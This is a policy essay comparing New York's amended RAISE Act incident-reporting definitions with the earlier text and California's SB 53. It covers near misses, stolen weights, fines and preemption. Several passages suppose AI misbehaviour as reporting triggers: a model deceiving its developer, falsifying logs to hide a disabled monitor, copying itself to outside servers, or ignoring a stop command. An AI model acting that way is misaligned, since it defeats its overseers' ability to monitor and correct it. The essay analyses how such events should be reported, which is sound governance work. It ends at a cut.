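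The bill does not define "loss of control", which replaces the June 2025 clause on autonomous behaviour. That clause was also vague, but it at least described something observable. The new phrase could mean that people tried to stop or correct a model and failed, or merely that the model did something nobody wanted. For example, an agent that manages hospital appointments might, against its instructions, move a patient's scan back by a month. If the patient died, it would be unclear whether the hospital had lost control of the agent or the agent had made a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to set up procedures that can tell a "technical bug" from a critical safety incident. This is sensible advice, but the bill gives companies little help in making that distinction.

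### Deceiving the developer

The deception clause is the part of the amended text closest to the old evidence test. It has several conditions, and an event must meet all of them.

This clause applies only if the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Deceiving customers is not enough, and deceiving an independent laboratory that tests the model may not be either. If a model openly switches off its monitoring software and logs that it did so, it has subverted a control without deceiving anyone, so its developer would not have to report the event under this clause.

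The deception must also aim to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that falsely reports having checked a calculation may have deceived its developer, but it has not interfered with the controls.

The exclusion for tests applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning this kind of deception. Suppose a developer is measuring how well a model writes software, and the model falsifies a log to hide that it has disabled a monitor. The exclusion doesn't apply, even though this happened in a laboratory, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. If the developer had built the test to see whether the model would falsify logs, the same behaviour would not be an incident, however alarming it was. Some cases will be unclear, because developers often run one test for several purposes.

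Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, whereas under the old evidence test the increase could be tiny. Since a catastrophic risk is by definition already a material one, the clause requires a material increase in a material risk. Like the old test, it sets no baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer could still argue that deception it had predicted did not increase the risk.

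In another way, the condition is easier to meet than it looks. Evading the developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and a model that tricks its developer to escape monitoring has nearly done that. The evasion must also be one that could plausibly lead to mass casualties or enormous losses. A model that hides copies of itself on outside servers could probably meet that standard, but hiding a failed software test from its monitor probably wouldn't be enough.

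*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, misstates this clause. It attaches the phrase about materially increased risk to the definition of catastrophic risk as well, which would make that definition circular, and leaves out the exclusion for tests.

### What became of the old kinds of incident

The table matches each event in the June 2025 definition with the closest clause in the amended one.

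| June 2025 text | Closest match in the amended text | Reportable now if nobody is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Known critical harm | Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | No, and harm was always necessary |
| Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | Loss of control, if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring |
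| Theft or misappropriation of weights, or unauthorized access to them | Unauthorized access or exfiltration, if death or bodily injury results | No |
| Escape of weights | Exfiltration or loss of control, if death or bodily injury results | Only if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring |
| Inadvertent release of weights | None by name; possibly unauthorized access, if death or bodily injury results | No |
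| Malicious use of weights | None by name; unauthorized access, if the user stole them and death or bodily injury results | No |
| Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | None | Only if the model caused the failure by deceiving its developer |
| Unauthorized use of a frontier model | None | No |

Any of these events would also be reportable if it led to harm from a catastrophic risk. The "only if" entries depend on the deception clause's other conditions too.

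The amended definition reduced coverage of failed controls and unauthorized use the most. If a filter fails and a user obtains instructions for a nerve agent, no clause applies until somebody uses the instructions. The same is true of a banned user who returns under a false name.

Gluck compared the June 2025 text with SB 53 in October 2025, before the amendments. She wrote that both laws covered comparable incidents and that New York's requirement of "demonstrable evidence" raised the bar for reporting. The kinds of incident are comparable, and the evidence test did exclude many events. But for an event that has hurt nobody, requiring evidence sets a far lower bar than requiring death or injury, and Gluck noted that New York's law required action even without confirmed harm.

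### Where the amended text reaches further

Some events are reportable only under the new definition, which can cover a single bodily injury even if it isn't evidence of a larger danger. If a frontier model operating laboratory equipment keeps running after a command to stop and burns a technician's hand, its developer probably has to report a loss of control. Under the June 2025 text, the developer would first have had to decide whether the burn was evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties.

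The casualty threshold for a disaster has also fallen, from 100 or more to more than 50. The financial threshold has risen very slightly, from at least $1 billion to more than $1 billion. A disaster caused by a model that evades control can now qualify even if the model's conduct isn't criminal.

The amended duty to report falls on every frontier developer, even one that has only begun its first training run, so more companies have to report. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If thieves copied a model halfway through its training, it might not yet be a frontier model, and the theft would then not count as a safety incident, even if someone later used the copy to hurt people.

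It's hard to say how many smaller companies this affects. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. xAI is not a small business by ordinary standards, which shows how few small companies could afford to train such a model. The count has probably risen since, and a company's status at the start of 2027 will depend on its 2026 revenue.

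New York's DIGIT must also set up a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident, which the June 2025 text did not provide. It must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. A security researcher who finds evidence of an injury could therefore alert the state even if the developer has not reported it.

### The wording beside SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk" in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. A word-by-word comparison with New York's subdivisions 3 and 4 turns up only these differences:

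- New York writes "fifty" where California writes "50", and omits the figure in brackets that California adds after "one billion dollars".
- New York uses letters and small roman numerals for paragraphs that California marks with numbers and capital letters.
- New York runs the items together with semicolons and a final "or", while California ends each with a full stop.

None of this affects the meaning. The two laws also have matching definitions of frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer, model weight and property, and the same rule on the value of shares.

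When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed SB 53 in July 2025, the bill still defined a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California later lowered the casualty threshold to 50. New York's threshold of 50 therefore came from California rather than from the RAISE Act's sponsors.

New York did not copy California's second definition of a critical safety incident, which is in the Labor Code as part of SB 53's whistleblower protections. That definition applies to all foundation models, including those below the frontier threshold, and it counts a compromise of weights that results in property damage as well as one that results in injury. It only identifies which employees have a job that entitles them to special protection, so it doesn't widen what a company must report.

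Writers on SB 53 often confuse the two versions. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* quotes the wider version and still calls it a high bar. That criticism is fair, and it applies more strongly to the narrower version. Gluck's chart adds loss of property to the clause on loss of control, though neither version includes it there.

The provisions around the definition differ in ways that could affect how each state applies the same words:

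- SB 53 tells courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". S8828 has no such instruction, so the wider reading of "materialization" may have a better chance in California.
- California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold, though it doesn't require them to. New York is silent on this.
- California has no counterpart to New York's requirement of a link to the state, or to its exemptions for academic research and Empire AI.
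- California's law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. New York's has no equivalent.
- New York says expressly that a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. SB 53 contains no such clause.
- Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, but New York also wants a copy of each federal report at the same time.

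California's law has been in force since January 2026, so its officials will have had a year to interpret the shared wording before New York's begin. It is uncertain how much New York can learn from them, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and California will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page of the California agency that receives the reports, links to a portal for submitting them but contains no guidance on the definition.

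### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The two states differ much more in what a developer must do after an incident.

| | June 2025 text | Amended text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | Attorney general and homeland security division | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
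| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| What starts it | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Determining that it occurred, or learning of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Discovering the incident |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate rule | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
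| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whom the attorney general can fine | Large developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

The two states' deadlines can differ by more than the gap between 72 hours and 15 days, because the periods can start on different days. Suppose a company finds strong signs on 1 June that an injury resulted from a theft of its model's weights, and its investigators become certain on 1 July. If the signs were enough for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is 4 June. California has no clause on reasonable belief, so the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 1 July and has until 16 July. Since an event that qualifies in one state will nearly always qualify in the other, a company that operates in both will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

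New York's reasonable-belief rule has less effect than it would have had under the June 2025 definition. A developer that strongly suspects a theft also needs facts that connect the theft to a death or an injury before it can reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

The 24-hour rule has the same limitation. It applies when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and outside the deception clause an event only becomes a critical safety incident once harm has occurred. The Institute for Law & AI reads the identical California rule as mostly covering cases in which some harm has happened and more is imminent. Neither state's 24-hour rule requires a developer to call the police if it learns that a stolen model is about to be used in an attack but nobody has been hurt yet.

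The urgent warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. Wiley's lawyers read New York's 24-hour rule as an addition to the report to DIGIT, which is still due within 72 hours. That seems right, because the two reports go to different recipients and serve different purposes, although the 72-hour duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could suggest that one replaces the other.

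The report has hardly changed since the June 2025 text, except that it must now state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

The attorney general enforces the reporting requirement through civil actions but no longer receives incident reports directly. DIGIT receives them and must consider passing them on to the attorney general, but it may decide not to. DIGIT can fine companies $1,000 a day for missing or false ownership filings, but not for failing to report an incident.

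New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the amount depends on severity, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at $1 million". If a large developer concealed three incidents and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum total fine would be $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. Under New York's June 2025 text, it would have been $70 million.

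Neither California nor New York sets a fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to report. New York's amended text also drops the attorney general's express power to ask a court to order compliance. She may still be able to get such an order under an older New York statute against persistent illegality in business, because the amended text preserves remedies under existing law. The older statute makes no exception for companies with revenue below $500 million.

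## The case for reporting warning signs before anyone is hurt

Supporters of the June 2025 text wanted the state to hear about dangers in time to prevent harm. When the bill passed, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, gave two examples of what companies would have to disclose, both of which can happen without anyone being hurt: the theft of a dangerous model "by a malicious actor", and a model "behaving in a dangerous way". A few weeks later, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, wrote that "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now".

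Bores was especially worried about companies withholding what they know. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk he gave about two weeks before the vote, he compared AI developers to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes caused cancer and oil companies that knew about climate change. He was mainly defending the bill's safety plans, but the comparison applies at least as well to incident reports. He also thought competition between companies made the problem worse, writing in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that a race to market "punishes them for being reasonable". A company that admits to a frightening incident while its rivals keep quiet may lose customers, but it loses much less if the law makes every company report.

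Together with later research on incident reporting, the sponsors' statements support an argument in four steps:

1. Catastrophes are rare, so a state that hears only about harm will hear almost nothing.
2. Warning events are much more common, and they contain information that could help to prevent a catastrophe.
3. The developer is often the only one who knows about them.
4. If the developer can wait until someone is hurt, the state will learn of the danger too late.

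### Rare disasters and common warnings

The best numbers on near misses come from medicine. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. They cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

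It would be a mistake to apply these ratios to AI. Wei and Heim suggest only that near misses may be similarly valuable if AI incidents occur in similar proportions. A near miss in AI may also reveal less about the causes of serious harm than one in medicine. A nurse who notices a tenfold overdose just before giving it has found the mistake that would have killed the patient. An AI agent's clumsy break-in at a small company is less certain to have the same causes as a future attack that kills a hundred people. The June 2025 text dealt with this fairly well, because its evidence test required a link between the event and the risk of critical harm.

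The claim that a record of harm would be nearly empty doesn't depend on the ratios. It slightly exaggerates the problem with the amended text, under which a single injury can count as a safety incident if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control. But only a few companies train frontier models, and such injuries should be rare, so New York might go years without a report.

### What aviation learned from near misses

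Aviation has a widely admired system for collecting reports of near misses. If a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs towards another aircraft, but both planes land safely, she can describe the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. NASA removes the details that identify her and tells the industry about the hazards it finds. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use her report to punish her.

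People have sent ASRS more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. According to Wei and Heim, the system has revealed safety information unavailable from any other source. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, also uses ASRS as an example and mentions near misses among the things governments learn from monitoring other fields. The law California passed a few months later left out most near misses.

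The June 2025 text covered near misses but had none of the protections that encourage pilots to report theirs. It offered developers no immunity and no promise of confidentiality, and it required them to report directly to the attorney general, who could seek fines. A developer that reported a failed filter might have given the attorney general evidence that it had broken its separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place.

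Wei and Heim describe a consensus in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. They add that systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and holding people responsible for them, because people who fear a fine are less candid, and learning depends on candour.

A fine for failing to report only works if someone can discover the failure. This weakens one defense the bill's supporters could offer, that ASRS needs immunity because it is voluntary, whereas New York would have compelled developers to report. The argument for the bill assumes that the developer is often the only one who knows about a warning sign, so a dishonest developer would run little risk by not reporting it. An employee might have exposed the failure, but the legislature had removed the bill's protections for employees before the vote.

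Immunity alone might not have been enough. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railroads, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those later withdrew. Wei and Heim think participation could be low in AI too. AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

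Companies in some other industries have to report warning signs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reports of many events that could precede a large accident, even if the events came nowhere near causing harm. The National Transportation Safety Board likewise requires reports of some malfunctions that hurt nobody. Both use clear criteria, so operators can tell which events to report. New York's phrase "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" required much more judgement.

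These examples support collecting near misses, and the nuclear one supports making it compulsory. They don't support asking a company to decide whether an event is serious enough and then report it to a prosecutor. The amended text exempts incident reports from New York's public records law, but the same amendments removed from the definition of a safety incident most of the near misses whose reports would have been protected.

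### Who sees the danger first

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether reporting rules would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on rules from fields such as public health and finance, and applied them to ten documented cases. One criterion triggers an immediate response if AI helps someone with a weapon of mass destruction, if model weights are stolen or if a developer loses control of a model, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Another covers near misses. Using the criteria, they escalated five cases, assigned a lower-level alert to two and discarded three.

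They also describe "detection asymmetry". For most kinds of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it causes harm, and the developer has the least incentive to report it. People who could assess the harm, such as doctors or the police, don't see the event that led to it. In one of the ten cases, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Those conversations probably wouldn't have met either New York definition, but they show how a company can have warning signs that outsiders can't see.

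Outsiders sometimes see the danger first. In another of the cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords. A company's own monitoring can miss a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

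The claim that only the developer knows what happened is therefore strongest for stolen weights, failed internal controls and model misbehaviour inside the company, and weaker for misbehaviour that users can see.

### Why stolen weights are the hardest case for a harm requirement

Months may pass between a theft of model weights and the first injury, and by then there may be too many copies of the model to find. The best time to respond is before the copies spread. Police can try to trace the intruders and seize their servers, and other developers can check whether the same group has broken into their systems. The government can ask what the model can do and warn the most likely targets.

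According to Gomez and colleagues, reporting before harm occurs is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm that follows. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people catch it.

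A theft of model weights clearly leaves little time to act, and the developer usually can't see what the thieves do with them. It is harder to show that severe harm is likely, because a rival company might steal a model to study how it works and never hurt anyone. Under the June 2025 text, the developer would have had to consider this possibility before deciding whether the theft was evidence of increased risk. Gomez and colleagues avoid the problem by treating every theft of weights as urgent. This approach is simpler, and it is probably right for a model that could help make a biological weapon.

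Their study is weaker evidence on this point than it may seem. None of the ten incidents was a theft of weights, so their conclusion about thefts comes only from reasoning about the rules. They also acknowledge that other assessors might classify the same incidents differently. The California clause they quote is the wider one from the whistleblower rules.

Laws on data breaches may be a better precedent than aviation. They generally require a company to give notice when someone steals personal data, even if the thief hasn't yet used it for fraud. The reports often go to a state attorney general, and reporting doesn't give the company immunity. Wei and Heim cite research finding that mandatory reporting to attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred companies from unsafe practices. This is some evidence that reporting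 can work even when the reports go to a prosecutor.

Notice of a stolen model would be less useful to potential victims of an AI attack than notice of a stolen card number is to a customer, because she can cancel her card but nobody can disable a stolen model. A reporting requirement could still help prevent thefts, because a company that has to disclose every theft has a stronger reason to prevent one.

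Secrecy also gives thieves an advantage. Colman, a supporter of disclosure quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, argues that when companies hide security problems, only "the bad actors" know about them. A bill in Congress would require disclosure at an earlier stage than New York's amended text does. PYMNTS reported that the bill would give companies seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about unauthorized access to weights or a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

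An early report only helps if someone acts on it, and the June 2025 text did not require the two agencies that would have received reports to respond. Neither is an obvious expert on AI, so much of the benefit would have depended on how quickly they passed warnings to people who could use them, such as federal investigators.

### How researchers define an AI incident

Researchers haven't agreed whether near misses should count as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions used in laws and incident databases. Official definitions, including those of the European Union's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, mostly require harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for tracking AI near misses, and they leave open how much the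 law should require companies to report. Wider reporting could reveal problems that look trivial in single cases, but it would create more work for companies and officials.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national AI policies, makes explicit coverage of near misses or similar warning signs one of its six criteria for incident reporting. This shows that some experts consider such coverage good practice, but it is not evidence that the coverage prevents accidents.

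Some of this research misdescribes the New York law, which makes the amendment look less important than it was. Sidhu and colleagues describe the earlier version only by its thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion, and omit the four kinds of incident that could count without harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calls the law narrow but lists "security breaches" among the events it will capture, although a breach alone is not enough under the amended text.

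### "Ongoing and emerging risks"

The findings at the start of S8828 still contain much of the argument for early warning. According to the ninth finding in the New York State Senate's print, which also mentions "ongoing and emerging risks", reporting lets the government monitor the situation if models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public".

The amended definition covers ongoing risks better than emerging ones. If a stolen model has injured one person, the developer can warn the state in its report of an ongoing risk that the same copy might injure others. An emerging risk has not yet caused harm, so only the deception clause could cover it. A model could acquire a dangerous new capability without causing a reportable incident.

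The sixth finding fits the amended definition better, because it says that incident reporting helps people understand the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, which can include injuries that have already happened. The legislature may have meant different things in different findings.

A court can use the findings to interpret an unclear phrase, such as "materialization", but not to remove the plain requirement that a theft of weights result in death or bodily injury. A developer that wanted to follow the spirit of the law could report a theft that caused neither, but it would have no legal duty to do so and would gain no immunity.

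### Would developers have flooded the state with reports?

Critics of early reporting worry that companies would send the state so many trivial reports that officials would miss the important ones. In May 2025, Nathan Labenz put a version of this objection to Bores on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Labenz pointed out that AI coding tools often do things nobody requested. A friend's tool, for example, ran into an obstacle while working on a shared project and changed the database by another route. Labenz suspected that developers were already constantly seeing events that fitted the clause on autonomous behaviour.

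Bores replied that the clause might well apply "by itself", but that a developer had to report such an event only if it also affected the risk of critical harm. A developer wouldn't have to report that a janitor saw the company's code because an employee forgot to log out, but it would have to report that China had stolen the code. He said the bill was "largely, again, relying on the company's judgment".

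This convincingly answers the worry about the number of reports. The evidence test would have excluded almost all the everyday errors that Labenz had in mind. Labenz himself estimated that the bill would cover only around ten companies, so even several reports a month from each would have been far fewer than the 40,000 a year that ASRS handles.

However, the test would have moved much of the work to the companies, which would have had to examine an event before deciding it was trivial. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI monitoring systems can already produce more alerts than people can easily check. A developer might have had to sort through thousands of alerts to find the few it had to report.

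Bores's answers also showed how hard the test could be to apply. Labenz asked about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the company had released in some countries without completing an agreed safety review. Bores said that a similar release of a more powerful model "might" qualify, but probably wouldn't if the company had monitored its use throughout and then switched it off. He also described the test as whether an incident increased the risk, which was SB 1047's test, not New York's. If a sponsor of the bill could blur the two tests, company lawyers would probably have argued over the difference.

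A company that wanted to avoid embarrassment could have used the same uncertainty to report too little. Car manufacturers did something similar when federal rules were unclear about which safety documents they had to hand over. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and how one later recalled vehicles for the defects it had disputed. Similarly, some states' data breach laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

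The evidence test therefore addresses the objection that the state would have received too many reports, but it makes the state more likely to receive too few. The drafters could have reduced that risk by requiring developers to always report a few listed events, such as the theft of a complete set of model weights, and keeping the evidence test for everything else.

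## The case for a narrower definition shared with California

Governor Hochul defended the amended text mainly as a match for California's. In her signing statement, reproduced by EIN Presswire, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". In her approval memorandum, she gave a different reason, that the bill as drafted was not specific enough. But in the passages quoted by Berman and Oberfield and by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected to "broad compliance obligations" and did not mention the old definition of an incident. She also counted 72-hour reporting of critical safety incidents among the requirements that the agreement would add, although the June 2025 text already had a 72-hour rule.

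Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) wrote in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Hochul had not publicly explained why she moved the bill towards SB 53. They thought she probably moved the bill because SB 53 seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

Anyone making the best case for the new definition therefore has to assemble it, partly from developers' and trade groups' complaints about the bill. The case consists of three separate arguments: that an injury is easier to establish than a risk, that developers need the same definition in New York and California, and that officials should hear about the most serious events first.

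### What the industry objected to

Most of the documented opposition to the RAISE Act had little to do with incidents. In R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter about an earlier version of the bill, eight organizations objected to the yearly audits, the reviews before a model's release and holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) repeated the last objection when it urged Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, told her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

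The trade association NetChoice made the fullest complaint about vagueness. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) called standards such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonably foreseeable" misuse "perilously ambiguous". The settlement removed the ban on deployment, which had used the "unreasonable risk" test. "Reasonably foreseeable" affected what counted as an incident, because it was one of the conditions for counting harm by another person as critical harm. The amended text still has that problem, since a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable".

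The AI Alliance, an association of open-source developers and researchers, objected to the definition itself after the vote. On a campaign page, it argued that developers would have to monitor what people did with published model weights and report unauthorized use within 72 hours, which it called "infeasible". Its letter two days before the vote had complained of "vague standards", but was referring to the safety protocols (AI Alliance, 2025).

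This overstates the duty, because the reporting rule did not require developers to look for incidents. But an open-source developer that heard about misuse would have had to assess each case, even though it could not recall its weights. The amended text removes nearly all of this work, because access to weights published for everyone is hardly ever unauthorized.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, made the most direct criticism. On X in June 2025, he called the definition of a safety incident "extremely broad/unclear" and the 72-hour deadline very short, and warned that unnecessary reports would distract from the big issues. Anthropic had not taken an official position, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Bores replied to Clark that financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents and that the first report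 could be short.

Clark's objection is good evidence that at least one leading developer expected trouble with the wording. Berman and Oberfield also list the narrower definition among the industry's successes, writing that the changes made "only more egregious acts reportable". But the campaign against the bill was not solely about the definition.

### Is an injury easier to establish than a risk?

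Doctors can usually agree on whether someone is injured, but two competent engineers can read the same server log and disagree about whether a future disaster has become more likely, and neither can prove the other wrong. Under the June 2025 text, a company would have had three days to decide and could have been fined up to $10 million for deciding wrongly, which is unfair if it could not have known what the law required.

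A definition based on injuries may also be easier to defend in court. Hedger argued that the bill compelled speech by making companies describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm, citing a federal appeals court's decision in one of NetChoice's own cases. He didn't apply this argument to incident reports, but it would be stronger against a report on why an event made mass casualties more likely than against a report that somebody was hurt.

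The injury requirement removes less doubt than it seems to, because a developer also has to work out whether the injury resulted from the theft of its model or from a loss of control, and the amended text does not define "loss of control". The developer gains certainty mostly because it seldom has to ask these questions, which usually don't arise unless someone has been hurt.

The deception clause brings back some of the old uncertainty. A developer whose model has falsified a log must decide whether the model was deceiving it or had made a mistake, and then whether the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", again within three days and without a baseline. Injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control should be rare, but developers watch their own models every day, so their lawyers may well argue about deception more than any other part of the definition. The problem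 is still smaller than it was under the June 2025 text, because every popular product has unauthorized users and controls that sometimes fail, while few everyday errors involve a model tricking its developer to get around monitoring.

The deception clause also makes the injury requirement elsewhere in the definition harder to defend. If a company can judge within 72 hours whether its model's deception shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, it should be able to make the same judgement about the theft of the model.

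Bores's comparison with financial services is useful. The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, already makes banks and insurers report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours if they are reasonably likely to materially harm the company's operations, even if they haven't yet. A bank can judge a threat to its own operations much more easily than an AI company can judge the risk of mass casualties, but companies often have to comply with laws that use inexact terms. Ranjit Singh, of the research institute Data & Society, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", which he described as a common issue for many laws.

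The legislature could also have kept the June 2025 definition and clarified its terms. The drafters might have used definitions like these:

| June 2025 term | Possible definition | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Demonstrable" evidence | A log, test result or other record that an outsider could check | Developers might keep fewer records |
| "Increased" risk | A risk higher than in the developer's latest written assessment | A developer could set its estimate high to avoid reporting |
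| "Critical failure" of controls | The failure of a control that the safety protocol relies on to prevent critical harm | How long or how often the control must fail |
| Behaviour "other than at the request of a user" | Breaking into a system, copying its own weights or disabling a monitor without being told to | New kinds of misbehaviour that the list leaves out |

The drafters would not have needed even this much for stolen weights. Engineers can establish that someone has copied a complete set of weights without predicting anything, and until its last amendments SB 53 covered such thefts even when no one was injured. Certainty is therefore a weak reason to require an injury before a theft counts as an incident. It is a better reason for autonomous behaviour, because any list will be incomplete and any general phrase will be vague.

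The settlement also cut the maximum fines by 90%, so a company that misjudged a doubtful case would have risked a much smaller fine even under the old definition.

### One definition for two states

After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy and creating clearer expectations". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told *The New York Times* that he still preferred a federal standard but that having both states' laws was "a big step in the right direction". Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Anthropic also supported the Act. Lapowsky's sources said that during the negotiations Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June 2025 language to California's, although she did not report which parts.

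A common definition saves work at the hardest step, when a developer's engineers and lawyers have to find out what went wrong and decide whether it qualifies as an incident. They make that decision only once, and guidance from either state may help them in both. They still have to report to a different office in each state by a different deadline, but both reports are short, so this reduces the benefit only slightly.

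For companies this large, though, the benefit is modest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. This may be true of AI laws in general, but very few small businesses can afford to train a frontier model. If New York had kept its June 2025 definition, a developer would have investigated each event once and then applied two legal tests. It could not have used New York's test for both states, because California also requires reports of some injuries that reveal no wider danger.

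New York's lawmakers were willing to depart from California's law when they kept the shorter deadline, set a higher fine for repeat violations and required large developers to file ownership details. The wish for uniformity therefore doesn't explain why the definition had to match when these other rules did not. It also favors a narrow definition over a wide one only because California had already enacted the narrow one.

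An identical definition also makes New York's reports less useful. Lapowsky pointed out that large developers already had to follow the same rules in California, so a copy would be largely redundant. New York will often learn of incidents sooner than California, and its attorney general can bring her own case, but it will learn of few incidents that California doesn't.

The argument for uniformity gets stronger as more states pass laws. A similar law in Illinois, which also requires independent audits, takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A developer would find it harder to keep track of separate definitions in ten states than in two. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials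 could compare those reports more easily if "incident" meant the same thing in every state.

The Trump administration and much of the industry take the argument for uniformity further and want a single national rule, with no state definitions at all. Companies offer the same models across the country, and even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law), told the December panel that catastrophic risks crossing state lines were a federal matter. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an executive order cannot repeal state laws,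 and by the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed a statute to override them. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed changing this so that more protective state laws would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. Her party won both houses of Congress that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so her version has a better chance from January. If Congress adopted it together with a definition that covered near misses, New York's narrower definition would probably be preempted.

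### Should a small office see only grave events?

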